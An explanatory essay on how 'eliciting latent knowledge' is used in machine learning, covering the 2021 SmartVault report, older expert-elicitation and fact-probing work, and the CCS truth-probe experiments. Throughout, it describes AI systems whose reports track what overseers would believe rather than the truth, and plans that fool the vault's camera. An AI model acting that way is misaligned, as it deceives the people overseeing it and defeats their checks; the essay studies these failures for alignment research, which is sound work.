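# How the meaning of "eliciting latent knowledge" changed in machine learning papers

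## The problem set out in the 2021 report

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment. They asked how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows when people cannot check the answer, and they wanted a method that would work however training had shaped the system's thinking. Machine learning researchers have since applied the phrase, usually shortened to ELK, to other work: classifiers meant to detect truth from a language model's internal state, lie detectors, tests in which one team puts a secret in a model and another tries to find it, and ways of getting better answers out of a model. Judging how far these uses have moved requires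 understanding the original problem, which was more unusual than its name suggests.

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds it examples, measures its error as a number called the loss, and gradually changes the parameters to reduce the loss, usually by gradient descent. While the trained network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations, and nobody designs what these stand for. Knowledge is "latent" when a model has computed it but does not output it. An abstract for a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the example of a video model that may infer where objects are and how fast they move because this helps it predict the next frame.

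### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues built their argument around an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building with a diamond and a camera inside. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People watch some of the predicted videos and judge how good the outcomes look, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating from the second model.

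Under this arrangement, people have to understand only the result, not the actions that produce it. This makes the system powerful, but it also allows plans that only appear to protect the diamond. One action sequence may keep the thief out, while another may let the diamond be stolen and leave a convincing fake, or feed the camera a picture of a diamond. All of these produce the same video and get the same rating, so the ratings don't steer the search away from plans that fool the camera.

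Christiano and colleagues did not object to the owner installing more cameras, but they expected a clever enough plan to defeat those too, and they disliked having the owner keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. They started instead from the predictor. If it correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, it has presumably predicted the tampering too. So the owner should be able to ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

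### Two reporters with the same training loss

Asking requires something that answers. The authors attached to the predictor a second output, the reporter, which shares the computation by which the predictor figures out what is going on and turns it into answers in plain language. Training the reporter is a case of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of specially prepared data. (Pre-training, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the usual division, is the more expensive stage before it, which gives a model its general abilities.)

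People have to label the training data, and they can label only the cases they understand. The obvious strategy is therefore to start with a weak AI running the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and if it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for them to notice. People label these easy cases, and the reporter learns to answer them correctly. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when a strong AI runs the vault and the video is misleading.

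To examine whether that hope is justified, the report supposes that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached, so that one can infer the rest from a few observed values. Under these assumptions, two quite different reporters do well in training.

The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to the matching value.

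The human simulator takes the action sequence and the video, including the predicted part, simulates how a person would reason about them, and reports what that person would conclude. It does not use the predictor's inferences about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
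| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only cases like those in the top two rows can enter the training data with reliable labels. On these the two reporters give identical answers and so have identical loss, which means the data doesn't determine which one gradient descent produces. If the people labelling make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator doesn't, so the human simulator has the lower loss. If the vault's reporter is a human simulator, the search is again rewarded for fooling people, and the reporter confirms their mistaken belief.

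*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still introduces the problem with this pair of characters, and in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about a generalised version of the human simulator.

### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

Real networks are surely messier than Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agreed, but held that this simplification didn't matter, because their rules require a training strategy to work on any predictor that is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, including one that uses a Bayes net.

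The report tests training strategies through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. If the builder can't show that the scenario makes no sense, the strategy fails, however unlikely the scenario is. Christiano had already taken this approach in *My research methodology*, where he wanted algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of disaster, regardless of how the facts about neural networks turn out. The standard is strict because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may appear to work for years and then break quickly, leaving little time to find another. The approach is also fast, since researchers can rule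 out many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

The builder first proposes better training data. One person operates the vault using a trick that another person would miss, then labels the outcome from inside knowledge. This catches a reporter that imitates the onlooker. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal onlooker, one who checks for every software flaw that any person could have thought of. This reporter answers correctly about every human trick but misses an attack that relies on physics people do not know. The builder then has AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker objects that gradient descent may reach some knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. Teaching that knowledge would then take much more computation than the predictor did, while "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that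 takes only a little more. Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, found by gradient descent within the same computation budget. The breaker answers that the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer say where the diamond was.

That last reply is ontology mismatch, in which the model's concepts do not line up with human ones. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, or predict society from principles about the spread of ideas that never mention individual beliefs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worried most about mismatches too messy to describe in either of these ways, and suspected that large language models already did some of their thinking in alien terms. *ARC's first technical report*, the short announcement of the 2021 report, calls the mapping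 between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. When ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies a little later, it wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that all its counterexamples rested on a mismatch of this kind. It also suspected that better data alone would never be enough, and that a solution would have to involve looking inside the model.

The 2021 report also considered adding a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises some feature of a model besides its wrong answers. A penalty on complexity can select the wrong reporter. The direct translator needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but a dictionary between distant languages can be very long. The report's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells,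 while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. To report whether such an object is present, the direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler of the two, so the penalty selects it.

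A subtler proposal is to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video, so the direct translator can answer early, whereas the human simulator seems to need the finished footage. The breaker responds with a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber rigs the camera, the theft is still uncertain, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict either the truth or the human belief, whichever comes sooner, therefore finishes before the direct translator and answers that the diamond is safe.

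Other penalties, including one on inconsistent answers across different inputs, did somewhat better. The report does not treat every counterexample as conclusive, but it does not accept any of the strategies as a solution.

### The formal statement, and what counts as knowing

An appendix puts the problem more exactly. Take an ordinary training run, with its architecture, its loss function and its method of optimisation, and call the resulting model M. A solution has to supply a changed architecture and a changed training procedure, using a similar amount of computation, which together yield a model M⁺. This has the same inputs and outputs as M, except that after producing its other outputs it can answer a question Q in natural language. It must satisfy three requirements:

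- M⁺ runs in about the same time as M.
- When nobody asks it anything, M⁺ has about the same loss as M.
- When somebody asks Q, M⁺ gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The limits on time and loss exist because of competition. If honest systems were much slower or less capable, someone would have a motive to build dishonest ones. The requirement on answers does not demand that they be true. If the thief has fooled the predictor along with everyone else, the predictor can say that the diamond is safe and still pass.

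The problem depends on what it means for a model to "know" something, and Christiano and colleagues had no definition. They instead listed signs that together make a strong case that a model knew the right answer. Suppose a model answers that the diamond is in the room when it is not. The case is strong if the following all hold. The question is about the world and has one plain meaning, and its two possible answers are very different. The diamond's location has visible effects that people roughly understand. The model has full command of the relevant words, can predict how people would use them even in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly wherever people could tell for themselves. The location matters to the model's own task, and some feature of its computation reliably tracks it, which lowers the model's loss. The same feature is at work on this input, so the model's output suits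 a world where the diamond is gone much better than one where it is still there.

The most important requirement is a causal link. A number inside a network may correlate with the truth, but that correlation must also be part of the reason the model performs well. The report admits that it has no way to test for these signs in an arbitrary model, and it leaves the verdict to human judgement. This was defensible because the report aimed only to reject strategies and could limit itself to failures that nobody would dispute. It is much less helpful to someone who has a real network and thinks that a method has succeeded.

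The report also keeps the questions easy by limiting the "narrow" version of ELK to questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. The AI has to say whether the diamond is in the room. An AI that knows about viruses doesn't have to explain them to people who believe that bad air causes influenza, or decide whether a strawberry assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry. The report separates facts like the diamond's location from questions about the AI itself, such as what it is trying to do or whether it is lying.

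### Five conditions

The five conditions below are an interpretation of Christiano and colleagues' text, which doesn't include a checklist. They are meant for judging how close a later study comes to the problem the text describes.

1. The questioner cannot check the target answers. In the vault, these are the answers about tampering that no one could notice. The authors remarked that with ground truth for such cases, meaning correct answers from some other source, they would be in better shape, because training could then reward the direct translator.
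2. A human simulator fits the same training data. Correct answers in training are then no evidence about which reporter has emerged.
3. The method must work however training shaped the model. It may not depend on the predictor being small, or tidy, or given to thinking in human concepts.
4. The method may cost little more than ordinary training, in computation and in performance on the original task.
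5. The output answers a plain question about the world. A verdict on whether the model is lying, or on what goal it has, is an answer to something else.

Experimenters can meet some of these conditions more easily than others. They can imitate the first by keeping the ground truth from the method and using it only to mark the results. They can arrange the second by choosing training examples on which the truth and the human view agree. They can also measure cost. But no number of successful experiments can establish the third condition, because it covers models that nobody has trained, though a single clear failure shows that a method does not meet it. It is therefore fair to ask which of the other four conditions an experimental paper kept and what its evidence suggests about the third, but not to blame it for leaving the worst case unsolved.

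### Broad and narrow uses in the report itself

The five conditions describe the worst-case problem, but the 2021 report also uses "ELK" more broadly. It first describes the problem simply as training the predictor to report its latent knowledge of off-screen events. Later it defines ELK as the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge from a model trained with gradient descent. In explaining why the research is exciting, the report uses the term "worst-case ELK" for the search for a way of training that makes a system disclose its knowledge "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally" (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the common form of gradient descent). The qualifier "worst-case" would be redundant if ELK already meant the worst-case problem. The report also describes optimists who expect ELK to be easy in practice, perhaps because ordinary training on easy questions will generalise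 well. That expectation makes sense only if ELK means the goal of getting honest reports, whatever standard of proof is applied.

(Their own word "narrow" cuts across this distinction. It limits the questions to plain ones and has nothing to do with the worst case, so an experiment on today's models can be narrow in their sense while using ELK broadly.)

The report explains in a footnote that "narrow ontology identification" was also considered as its title, after an older problem that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on. It chose a new term that would mean more to people who think mainly about machine learning, but acknowledged that the broader problem probably includes many other difficulties and that the older name might have kept research better focused.

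The 2021 report called interpretability-based approaches to ELK "extremely closely related" to those based on fine-tuning. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If a single artificial neuron represented the diamond's presence, researchers could check for the diamond by reading that neuron's activation. A common tool for this kind of reading is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, for instance whether a statement is true. Researchers who hold the ground truth often score a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) relies on AUROC because it needs no fixed cut-off between "true" and "false", but for the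 same reason it does not show how many false alarms to expect at any particular cut-off.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the hard cases as those in which familiar human concepts are "a very complicated function of model internals". In the worst of these, picking out the concept takes more complexity than the predictor itself has. A reporter or an interpretability tool can then create the structure that people hope to find in the predictor. If a probe easily reads truth from a current model's activations, it therefore shows that this model is an easy case, at least for the statements tested. That result is useful, but it does not solve the hard cases.

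Another appendix drops the worst-case standard and considers what researchers should do if they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. It proposes training many reporters with different penalties and different data, and treating an action as suspect if any one of them reports tampering, because a reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will most likely fail by saying what a person would have said. It also proposes using every available method for improving human judgement. According to the appendix, this approach might plausibly cope with ontology mismatch in practice, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run their own searches and optimisations. This is ordinary engineering advice offered under the heading of ELK, and it is not meant to satisfy the third condition.

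A researcher who later used the phrase for an experiment on an existing model could therefore cite the 2021 report for support, provided that readers knew which sense was meant. Short summaries of the problem made readers less likely to know this. The LessWrong forum's entry calls ELK an open problem in AI safety and repeats the opening question about cameras and off-screen events, but it omits the reporter, the human simulator and the requirement that a solution work in the worst case.

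## How other fields used the same words before and after 2021

A reader who saw the phrase in one of these short summaries could easily have thought it referred to older work. Builders of expert systems had been eliciting knowledge for decades, a 2019 paper in *Nature* had "latent knowledge" in its title, and researchers were eliciting facts from language models with fill-in-the-blank sentences. All these fields kept using the words after December 2021, mostly for problems that have little in common with the SmartVault.

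### Getting knowledge out of people

In the 1970s and 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by applying hand-written rules. Feigenbaum, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), called this work knowledge engineering and listed acquiring the experts' knowledge as one of its important technical problems. One such system, PUFF, interpreted lung-function tests with 55 if-then rules that no medical textbook contained. Somebody had to get such rules from a specialist, which was slow. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, called this step a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". They reviewed two systems whose builders had started by interviewing an expert, one of which helped engineers choose a method of structural analysis.

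Knowledge elicitation became the usual name for this step. Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, asked them to sort concepts or think aloud, and sometimes sent them a questionnaire. Sohail and Khan (2009), in *Knowledge Elecitation for Factors Affecting Taskforce Productivity*, sent one to 105 experts in Pakistan and got 61 replies. The respondents rated interest in the job as the most important factor and reasoning capability as the least.

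Human expertise can be latent in a fairly strict sense, because specialists who recognise a pattern at a glance may no longer be able to put into words the knowledge they are using. But they share a language and most of their concepts with the interviewer, and they can object to the finished rules. Christiano and colleagues could not assume any of this about an AI.

Statisticians elicit something more exact. O’Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes it as expressing an expert's knowledge of an uncertain quantity in the form of a subjective probability distribution. Economists often attach a payment, because people may have reasons to misreport a probability, or may not bother to think about it. A scoring rule sets the payment so that honesty is the best policy. Suppose a woman privately gives an event probability *q* and reports *p*. Under the quadratic rule she pays a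 penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so she expects to pay

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Her report doesn't affect *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The rule works because somebody eventually sees whether the event happened. In the SmartVault, people may never find out that the diamond is gone. The owner could instead base the penalty on what people come to believe, but that would reward the human simulator.

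### Latent knowledge in journal abstracts

"Latent knowledge" also had a separate use in chemistry. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained word embeddings on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. Each embedding is a list of 200 numbers that represents a word. The training program, Word2vec, learns to predict which words occur near a given word, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Nobody built chemical knowledge into the program, but the five materials whose embeddings were closest to that of a well-known lithium-ion battery cathode were all lithium-ion cathodes too.

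The more surprising result concerned thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. The team took 7,663 compounds that had never appeared in an abstract alongside the word "thermoelectric" or related words, and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to that of "thermoelectric". To test whether such rankings predicted later research, the team retrained the embeddings on abstracts from before various cutoff years. On average, researchers were eight times more likely to study a top-50 compound as a thermoelectric within five years than a randomly chosen compound not yet studied for this purpose. CuGaTe₂, now among the best thermoelectrics known, would have been in the top five four years before researchers reported it in 2012.

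Here the knowledge is latent in a literature, meaning that many papers together imply it but no single abstract states it. No one trained the embeddings to answer questions about what they contain, and there is no gap between what they represent and what they output.

However, the historical test partly measures how well the method anticipates researchers, who may take up a material because it is promising or because it is close to what they already work on. In support of this, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that, on the same data, a model that also took account of where human scientists were working beat the baselines by 100% on average. Still, the embeddings did carry some information about the materials themselves. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, Tshitoyan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between their ranking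 and the measured power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance, compared with 0.31 for a large set of quantum-mechanical calculations.

This sense of the phrase was still in use when the 2021 report appeared. On 8 December of that month, Ravanmehr, Blau and colleagues published *Supervised learning with word embeddings derived from PubMed captures latent knowledge*, which concerned protein kinases and cancer. Papers still use the phrase this way. *Semantic Embeddings of Chemical Elements for Enhanced Materials Inference and Discovery* (2025) lists "uncovering latent scientific knowledge" among the achievements of language processing in materials science, and the review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) calls the 2019 study the "defining demonstration" that embeddings can reveal associations never stated in the literature.

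### One blank and three prompts

The research that looks most like ELK tests language models for facts. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a language model could replace a database of facts. They mainly tested BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a sentence with a gap. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap with the right word.

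One of the sentences Petroni and colleagues used was "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position." The larger version of BERT failed because it ranked the right answer, "midfielder", third at 9%, behind "centre" at about 14% and "center" at about 11%. Across about 34,000 facts of 41 kinds, the larger version was right 32.3% of the time and the smaller version 31.1%. Always giving the most frequent answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%. The right word was among the larger version's top ten guesses in around 60% of cases. Petroni and colleagues had written one sentence pattern, or prompt, for each kind of fact. They noted that other wordings sometimes did better, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge the models contained.

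Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and reused the connecting words as prompts. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of facts, on average about 950 for each kind of fact, and kept those that produced the most correct answers. For sporting positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

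Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, let the model's own gradients write the prompt. Their search starts with a row of placeholders between the subject and the gap. It picks a placeholder and gives every word in the vocabulary the score

**w** · ∇ log *p*(*y*),

where **w** is the word's embedding, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the placeholder's embedding. The score estimates how much the right answer would gain if that word went into that place. The search tries out the highest-scoring words, keeps the best one and repeats. Jiang and colleagues had experimented with gradients too, but found the method unstable and the English unnatural. Shin and colleagues accepted the unnatural English.

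| Prompt for sporting position | Where it came from | Accuracy on this kind of fact | Accuracy of the method over all 41 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays in ___ position | Written by hand | 0.5% | 31.1% |
| X plays at ___ position | Paraphrase | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| X played colors skier ↔ defensive ___ | Gradient search | 41.7% | 42.9% |

All these figures are for the smaller BERT with a single prompt for each kind of fact. A slightly longer prompt, found using gradients, brought overall accuracy to 43.3%. Jiang and colleagues reached 39.6% by combining many prompts and learning how much weight to give each.

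The extra facts came partly from BERT itself, since nobody changed the model, but a prompt tuned on hundreds of right answers can also add information. Shin and colleagues did not let the search use proper nouns or any word that was an answer in the training data, but they still found that their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. Jiang and colleagues checked for something similar by giving every distinct answer equal weight, however often it occurred. On that measure, their weighted combination of prompts improved on the handwritten prompts by only 3.8 points, from 22.8% to 26.6%, compared with 8.5 points on the ordinary measure. Some of the apparent knowledge was therefore probably better guessing of common answers.

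They also calculated that BERT would score 52.6% if a fact counted as known whenever any of the candidate prompts produced it. But this figure doesn't help someone who wants an answer, because they would already need to know the answer to pick the prompt that worked.

### What these experiments elicit

The researchers already knew every fact they were asking for, and they used some of the facts to choose prompts and the rest to score the model's answers. Training had rewarded the model for restoring missing words, not for satisfying a questioner, so it hadn't encouraged misleading answers. The obstacle to extracting the model's knowledge was clumsily worded prompts.

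This kind of research resembles the 2021 problem in some ways. The questions are plain questions about the world, and prompting takes little effort and doesn't change the model. But it has no counterpart to the theft that nobody can detect. BERT learned to predict the word a human writer had used, and for nearly every fact in these tests, the true answer is also what people write. A system that reported the state of the world would therefore score almost the same as one that reported what people say about it.

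A side experiment by Shin and colleagues separated two such explanations. They gave BERT a sentence that stated a fact and then asked for that fact, and it answered correctly 90.7% of the time. It could have taken the answer from the sentence or from its training. So they falsified the sentences, for example by moving the birthplace of the actor Ryo Kase from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the altered text. Even with prompts regenerated for the altered data, accuracy fell to 56.4%, so much of the earlier success had come from training. The test required controlling the sentence and knowing what each explanation predicted, so the owner of the SmartVault can't run a similar one for tampering that nobody can detect.

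"Elicit" was already a routine word in this field before the 2021 report. In June 2021, *BERTnesia* (2021) referred to "quite a few recent works" on prompts that are better at "eliciting knowledge from BERT". The idea that a model may know an answer but miss it because the question is badly worded was also common, and *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) explains it without suggesting deceit. The problem persists in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in a multiple-choice science test, and accuracy fell by about 12 or 13% in models with one to eight billion parameters. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing.

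### The older senses in 2025 and 2026

Four recent papers show how easily a search for the phrase can return work that uses similar words in a different sense. The title of *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) nearly matches the phrase, but "latent" there refers to a person, such as a student whose skills a tutor cannot observe directly. The language model chooses the next question by estimating how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the student. The paper relates this idea to the classical statistical treatment of latent variables as unobserved data.

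Cervera (2026), in *Expert Mind*, uses "the knowledge elicitation problem" in its 1980s sense. He proposes interviewing engineers in the energy industry before they retire and storing their answers for a chatbot to retrieve. The design has no experimental results yet. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, also interview experts, but to produce training data for language models. They trace their method to the knowledge engineering of the expert-systems era. They compared 20 pieces of reasoning drawn out in conversation with 20 the same expert wrote alone, and three language models acting as judges rated the conversational ones far more natural. This method moves knowledge from a person into a model, which is the reverse of ELK.

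A biomedical paper, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026), comes closest to ELK in wording. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi studied which facts a model learns quickly in fine-tuning. Each fact paired a medical term with its catalogue number. They counted a fact as "latent knowledge" if the model, asked 50 times with some randomness before fine-tuning, gave the right number at least once. The model learned such facts in about 3 passes through the training data on average, against about 11 for the others. They credit the concept to earlier research on random sampling from models.

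None of the four refers to the 2021 report where it introduces its terms, and Cervera doesn't cite it at all.

### Telling the uses apart

It helps to ask who or what has the knowledge, why it is hidden, and how anyone would find out an answer was wrong.

| Use | What has the knowledge | Why it is out of sight | What exposes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | A specialist | The specialist has never put it into words | The specialist's own review, or the finished system's failures |
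| Scoring rules | A person with a private belief | The person may gain by misreporting it | The event itself |
| Mining of scientific text | Many papers taken together | No single paper states it | Later papers, calculations and measurements |
| Fact probing | A language model | The prompt is badly worded | A database |
| The worst-case problem | An AI system | Training may have produced a reporter that says what people would believe | Nothing available to the people asking |

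A paper's reference list is a quicker clue to which meaning it uses. Citations of Polanyi and Feigenbaum point to expert elicitation, Word2vec to text mining, and BERT with a Wikidata test to fact probing. Terms such as "human simulator" and "ontology mismatch" point to the 2021 report. These clues are not conclusive, because a paper can cite the 2021 report and then run a fact-probing experiment. It is more reliable to check whether the experiment includes cases where the truth differs from the answer people would give, and whether the method has to handle them without being told which answer is true.

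Some authors have combined the traditions. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi use "latent knowledge" for facts from a catalogue, so their study is fact probing under a name that alignment researchers would recognise. Shin and colleagues had already used "elicit" in 2020 for both prompts and the kind of probe that alignment researchers would later use to look for truth. They preferred prompts because a probe has its own trained parameters and may learn to predict a fact that the model never represented as such. High accuracy from a probe is therefore not enough to show that the model has the knowledge.

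## Searching activations for a truth direction

A probe trained without labels would avoid part of this difficulty. Nobody gives it the right answers, so if it produces them, the information must come from the model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train one. They worried that a model trained to imitate people may repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. In both cases the model might still represent the truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. Truth is also logically consistent, so a statement and its negation can't both be true. If few other features of a model are consistent in this way, searching for one that is might find the truth without labels.

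### Contrast pairs and a loss without labels

The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. The experimenter writes each question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The experimenter then runs the language model on both texts and records its activations at the end of each.

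The two sets of activations differ simply because one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues normalise each set by subtracting its average from every activation in it. This removes whatever all the texts in that set have in common.

A probe then turns each normalised activation φ into a probability that the text is true,

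*p* = σ(θ · φ + *b*),

where θ is a direction in activation space, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only θ and *b* and leaves the language model alone. It looks for the values that minimise, on average over all the pairs,

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the right-hand term adds a penalty unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. After training, the probe's answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no) is above 0.5.

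| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes (0.85) |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No (0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |

The top two rows have the same loss but opposite answers. Because the loss can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, someone has to decide which output means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and kept the better one. This requires correct labels, but only enough to choose between the two readings. They also sketched a way to make that choice without labels, using conjunctions.

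### What the probes recovered

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, sorting articles by topic, choosing the more plausible end to a story and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, and with a calibrated version that shifts the cut-off until half the answers fall on each side. They used a logistic regression probe trained on the correct labels as a ceiling.

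| Method | Average accuracy | Variation between prompts (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of the pair differences | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

These averages leave out one model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot on four of the other five models and did about two points worse on RoBERTa. The four-point gain is modest and leaves CCS more than twelve points below the labelled probe. Still, it was not obvious beforehand that anyone could sort true from false using unlabelled activations. A probe trained on one dataset also tended to work on others. Training only on Amazon product reviews gave an average of 71.8% across datasets, so the probes weren't just learning quirks of one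 task.

In the experiment closest to the paper's title, Burns and colleagues tried to make a model's output less accurate than its knowledge. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. The prefix had little effect on most of the models. But the calibrated zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's output seems to have diverged from what it represented internally, but the cause may have been the unfamiliar format rather than imitation of the errors. A footnote reports that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

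The paper's problem and the 2021 report's both concern knowledge that people can't evaluate, but the paper describes ELK as "a worst-case theoretical problem" and its own problem as "an empirical problem that we can make progress on using current models". It uses the name ELK only for the worst-case problem and presents its own as a related one.

In a December 2022 forum post about the paper's place in a wider plan for alignment, Burns described his stance as "non-worst-case" and assumed that a future model would not actively obscure its representations. He argued that a method which never uses human judgement has no built-in reason to fail when questions get too hard for people, so its success on questions people can answer would be some evidence that it works on harder ones. He also noted that the experiments had not shown, among other things, that anyone could separate what a model believes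 from what a human would say. He guessed that current models might represent only what a human would say. If so, even a perfect run of CCS on those models would recover the human simulator's answers.

### The consistency check of 2021

Christiano and colleagues had already considered a much more demanding consistency check to expose a bad reporter. They wanted to compare a reporter's answers across many different inputs, because a human simulator's answers may each be convincing on their own but contradict one another.

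In their example, a thief comes for the diamond. In 1% of cases the vault stops him, and in another 1% it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans share a feature, X, that looks innocuous but is the first step towards corrupting the camera, such as reading one memory location over and over. When X is present, the predictor assigns tampering a probability of 49%. People see X too but don't understand it, so they still put the chance at 1%.

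The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the cases with X. A human simulator attributes half of these to tampering and half to a successful defence, as a person would. Over all the cases with X, it reports tampering 25% of the time, a safe diamond 25% of the time and both together only 0.5% of the time. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both together 0.5% of the time, as independence predicts. The negative correlation distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator, so training could penalise that correlation.

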